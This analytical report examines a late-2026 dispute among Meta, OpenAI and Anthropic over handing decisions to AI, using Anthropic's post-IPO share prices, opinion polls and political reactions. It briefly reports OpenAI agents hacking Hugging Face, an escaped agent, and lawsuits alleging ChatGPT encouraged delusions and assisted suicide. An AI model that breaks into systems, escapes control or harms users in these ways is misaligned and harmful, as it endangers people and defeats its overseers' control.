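The language of human agency is useful to Meta mainly as a description of its own product, the promised personal superintelligence. People will only find an assistant that manages their diary, messages and money useful if they believe it works for them, and Meta has to persuade them of that while making its money from advertisers. Suppose a user asks the assistant to book dinner on Friday, and one of the restaurants nearby has paid for promotion. The user can't easily tell whose goals the assistant followed when it chose. Meta would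 therefore want to talk about empowerment regardless of what Anthropic believed.

The two companies are most likely to compete directly in recruitment. Wang's essay might appeal to researchers who dislike fatalism about superintelligence. It might equally put off those who noticed that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control, yet still runs a laboratory named after superintelligence.

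### Whether the dispute moved Anthropic's shares

If investors had taken the handover charge seriously, Anthropic's shares should have done worse than the market as the charge spread. The shares did badly at first. On Friday 20 November they hovered around $86 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). On Tuesday 24 November they fell below the $83 offering price for the first time, dropping to $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

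The whole market was also falling. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*, described the Friday as a rough end to a rough week. The table compares Anthropic with the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the exchange. The last column subtracts the index's percentage change from Anthropic's.

| Date | Anthropic's close | Change | Nasdaq's close | Change | Difference, in points |
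|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% (from $83) | 23,879 | −2.3% | +19 |
| 20 November | about $86 (during the day) | about −11% | 22,618 | −5.3% | about −6 |
| 23 November | $87.64 | about +2% | 24,090 | +6.5% | about −5 |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | 23,734 | −1.5% | −5 |
| 25 November | $82.79 | +1.1% | 23,586 | −0.6% | +2 |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | 24,130 | +2.3% | +9 |
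| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | 24,479 | +1.4% | +14 |

A few of these closing prices were calculated from later ones. For instance, the shares fell 6.54% to $81.91 on the Tuesday, so they had closed at about $87.64 on the Monday. The exchange was shut on 26 November for Thanksgiving.

Axios loosely connected the dispute with the share price. Mills wrote on Wednesday 25 November that the debate came amid a rocky debut for the stock, "which dipped below its IPO day price on Wednesday". That could mean the offering price of $83, the first trade at $111.50 or the first day's close of $97.17. The shares had already been below the last two since the previous week, so only $83 makes sense. They first fell below $83 on the Tuesday, though, the day before the Axios article appeared, so the article can't have caused that fall.

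Wednesday, November 25, is the best day for a test because Axios published in the morning and Amodei had replied by early afternoon. Anthropic's shares rose 1.07%, from $81.91 to $82.79. The Nasdaq fell 0.62%, from 23,733.54 to 23,585.80, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Anthropic beat the index by about 1.7 percentage points on the day its rivals' criticism made the most news.

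Anthropic's shares fell and recovered with the wider market that day, so the morning drop was not clear evidence of a reaction to the Axios article. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies* (2026) recorded that the shares opened at $78.00, down nearly 5%. The S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, also fell by as much as 3.2% that morning before recovering almost all of the loss. Betz's *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (2026) reported new inflation figures and tariff proposals alongside the fall.

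A difference of 1.7 points is also far too small to interpret. On the other five trading days after the debut, Anthropic's daily move differed from the Nasdaq's by about 8 points on average, in either direction. If the Axios article had lowered the share price by 3%, or about $45 billion of a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion, the effect would have been impossible to distinguish from swings of that size. Analysts usually deal with this by studying months of earlier trading to learn how a share normally moves with the market, but Anthropic had only four days of earlier trading.

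Anthropic's relative performance also depends on the index used. On 24 November its shares did 5 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq but slightly better than an index of chip companies, which fell 7.9%. 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026), a Chinese market report, named worries about AI safety as one cause of the day's losses. Those worries came from reports that employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too powerful to release safely, not from concerns about handing society over to AI.

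Judging by timing, Wang's essay is the statement most likely to have hurt Anthropic, because he posted it on a Sunday and the shares missed most of a large rally on Monday. But the rally began with Nvidia, which rose 31% after it brought back Jensen Huang, and there is no particular reason a change of chief executive at a chipmaker should lift Anthropic as much. The effect of Altman's remarks at DealBook can't be tested, because the shares had no market price until the following morning.

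Analysts who discussed the fall gave other explanations. Fiona Cincotta of StoneX pointed to a slowdown in data-centre construction, which could slow Anthropic's development. Peter Andersen, a fund manager, thought the IPO had probably been overpriced, "like most IPOs". Three brokers began covering the company that Tuesday with favourable ratings and price targets of up to $150.

The shares rose sharply after the Axios article, but the rise can't safely be credited to Amodei's reply either. The gain on 27 November came in a strong market, and the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November. Funds that copy those indexes had to own the shares by then, whatever the price. Dina reported an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered, so heavy buying before the deadline is a natural explanation for the 16% rise.

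Anthropic's shares kept rising after Amodei announced on 30 November that its next frontier model would be delayed, even though the delay is a much more concrete threat to growth than an argument about who should govern in the distant future. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported that the shares gained another 8.3% on 3 December and closed at a record. The closing price was about $121, some 46% above the offering price. The shares dropped more than 5% early the next morning. Another round of index buying is due on 21 December, when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100.

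## What was at stake in public opinion and politics

In the Axios article of 25 November, Mills reported that some AI leaders, whom she did not name, were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it was feeding a public and political backlash against the technology. Altman had come close to making the same complaint in public earlier that month. According to The Straits Times, he said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future" is "a terrible sales pitch". The phrase suggests that he was thinking about how the bargain sounds to voters, though he presumably dislikes the bargain itself too.

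Fear of a backlash gives a company two reasons to speak up for human control. The first is to reassure people about AI in general, because an angry public could hurt every lab. All three companies need data centres, for example, and in a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Castro, 57% of Americans opposed building one in their community. A county council deciding whether to let Meta build there won't care which lab's employees believe in a handover.

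The second is to let one company take the blame. If voters thought that only Anthropic wanted AI in charge, Congress might investigate Anthropic and leave its rivals alone. But for that to happen, a rival would have to keep telling the public that people who build AI want to give society away. That would spread the talk that Mills's unnamed leaders wanted to stop, and many listeners won't remember which company it was about.

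The backlash also had causes unrelated to superintelligence. In the same Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Talk of a handover could make the anger worse, but the anger would continue without it.

### What the polls measured

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults held that view, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of adults thought AI was developing too slowly.

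That question measures unease about speed, whatever the reason for it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Supporters of handover use self-driving vehicles as their easiest example.

In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the two parties hardly differed. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation. A company therefore has a lot to gain from being known as the one that wants human control. But Altman, Wang and Amodei all say they want human control, so the poll doesn't show which company deserves that reputation.

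*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which adds up to the widely quoted 73%. Even someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned about it. The question also doesn't measure opposition to a handover. The lab employee Teslo met expected a handover and preferred it to extinction, and he too could have answered "very concerned".

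Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. A promise to keep people in control does little to reassure the larger group, who would want to know which people would have that control.

An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, came closest to testing the argument that people should defer to a better decision-maker. It asked about reading medical scans, where that argument is strong, if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Just 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Only the 14% clearly gave up accuracy to have a human decide. Many of the 81% may simply want both for accuracy, thinking that two readers catch more tumours than one, so the 95% who wanted a human involved did not necessarily reject the argument.

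The most direct evidence on handover comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm best known for its work for Democrats. It asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, selected to represent the adult population, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the main results on 28 November:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
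| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". If so, better safety research won't win them over, because they dislike the future it is supposed to make possible. This favours Altman's language over Anthropic's usual emphasis on safety. It is less helpful to OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, since people also oppose a world without work and both companies are building agents that do people's jobs.

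The survey strongly suggests that a handover is not popular, but the measured level of opposition depends on the wording of the question. The results for an AI-run future and a world run by superintelligent AI differ by 8 points, though the two sound much the same. Most respondents also had no reason to have thought about the subject before. A voter who rejects an AI ruler in the abstract might still accept an AI that sets interest rates, especially if it had set them well for ten years. Surveys of this kind are poor at predicting how people would respond to a gradual handover, because they would never face the whole choice at once.

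Lovely had written two days earlier that nobody would vote for the race to replace people with machines. The finding that 58% would push a button to stop AI gives his claim some support. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. When Quinnipiac offered four options that month, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. The likeliest explanation is that the button question makes people who want AI to slow down choose between stopping it and leaving it alone, and many apparently choose to stop it.

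### How politicians used the theme

Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, made the argument in biblical terms. He told Axios that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Mills presented this as an example of the backlash AI leaders feared.

Moore was not responding to the dispute, though. In *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us*, Curi (2026) lists the remark as Moore's explanation of why people hate AI, and the interview came out the same morning as Mills's article. Moore believes voters fear losing control. He wants Congress to treat AI oversight as an "emergency" in the first 100 hours after Democrats take over, following midterm gains that Axios attributed partly to anger about AI. His other complaints were about billionaires and about members of Congress who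 trade stocks while promising to protect the public, and he did not distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI in any of these remarks.

Four senators demanded action on the day of Amodei's reply, in response to a different Axios story about employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic who feared that some models were too dangerous to release. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quoted Mark Kelly of Arizona calling for independent examiners inside the companies and Bernie Sanders of Vermont calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. These senators did not single out Anthropic. Sanders had already written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together in August, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026).

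Republicans in Congress are harder to classify. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September to press for a vote on their AI bill. By October, Hawley had also opened an investigation into OpenAI. Bernie Moreno of Ohio did single out Anthropic, accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of the IPO, as Stan (2026) reported on 5 October in *‘Panic-inducing’*. Anthropic therefore faced some critics who thought it too frightened of AI and others who thought it too willing to be ruled by it, and reassuring one group could easily confirm the other's suspicions.

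The White House gave little weight to either criticism. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and stressed competition with China, according to Sloan (2026) in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. Moore rejects that framing and describes the issue as "man versus machine".

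By 5 December, neither Congress nor the White House had visibly adopted the charge that Anthropic wants a handover. Ansari and Favreau, who had both responded to Wang's essay, wanted to restrain every frontier lab.

### Why each company struggled to speak for the public

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Each of the three companies had also given people specific reasons to doubt it.

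OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

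A company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from evaluators it has invited in, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Whoever is right, OpenAI's case has suffered some damage, because Altman's promise of human control relies on employees who are willing to report that control is slipping. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

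Five days later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI promises to empower its users, but if the states are right about ChatGPT, some users lost control of their own lives to it. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

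Meta has the longest record of such complaints. In October 2023 more than 40 states sued it, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively. Meta replied that it shared the states' aim of keeping teenagers safe and had introduced over 30 tools to support them and their families. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them. These cases matter more to Wang's argument than other scandals would because he and Zuckerberg promise people "agency", which the states accuse Meta of weakening for profit.

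Anthropic's lobbying was hard to reconcile with Amodei's position that democracy must govern AI. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If federal testers suspected that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but could not show that anybody was about to try, its developer could probably still release it. The bill would also override some state laws, when the states were doing more about AI than Congress.

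Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The leak made it easier to suspect that Anthropic wanted democratic control on terms it had written itself, although companies often draft bills for legislators and Amodei's later proposals included speed limits.

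Anthropic's own people also embarrassed it. Tao Lin, a researcher on its safeguards team, predicted in an interview that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable. According to Teslo, Lin agreed that people should be angry at AI developers, then added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the race to superintelligence who posts as So8res, accused Amodei of changing the subject. Lin's candour probably hurt Anthropic's popularity more, but evasion does more harm to a chief executive who asks people to judge him by what he has written.

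### Whether the exchange changed anyone's reputation

There is no good evidence that the dispute changed public opinion. The people who followed it most closely largely kept their original views. Williams still distrusted Anthropic, and Mowshowitz found nothing new in Amodei's denial.

The public had probably not noticed the dispute. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and the heads of several labs had called for a slowdown. If those events barely moved opinion, a few weeks of posts and interviews about handing control to AI probably didn't either.

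Later polls could test this if they asked about the companies by name, which the questions on pace, survival and handover did not. If trust in Anthropic fell while trust in OpenAI and Meta held steady, that would suggest that people blamed Anthropic alone. If trust in all three fell together, Mills's unnamed leaders were probably right to worry. The change would have to exceed about 4 points, which is the margin of error on the difference between two polls the size of AP-NORC's (2.9 multiplied by the square root of 2). News about jobs, lawsuits or another escaped agent could easily cause a shift of that size by itself.

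An experiment would separate these causes better. A pollster could show Altman's DealBook remarks to a random half of 4,000 people and nothing to the other half, then ask everyone how far they trust each company. A third group could read both the remarks and Amodei's reply, to test whether the reply repairs any damage or only makes more people aware of the accusation. The results would overstate the effect on the country, because most voters never read either statement, but they would show whether a company gains by talking about handover or makes people trust the whole industry less.
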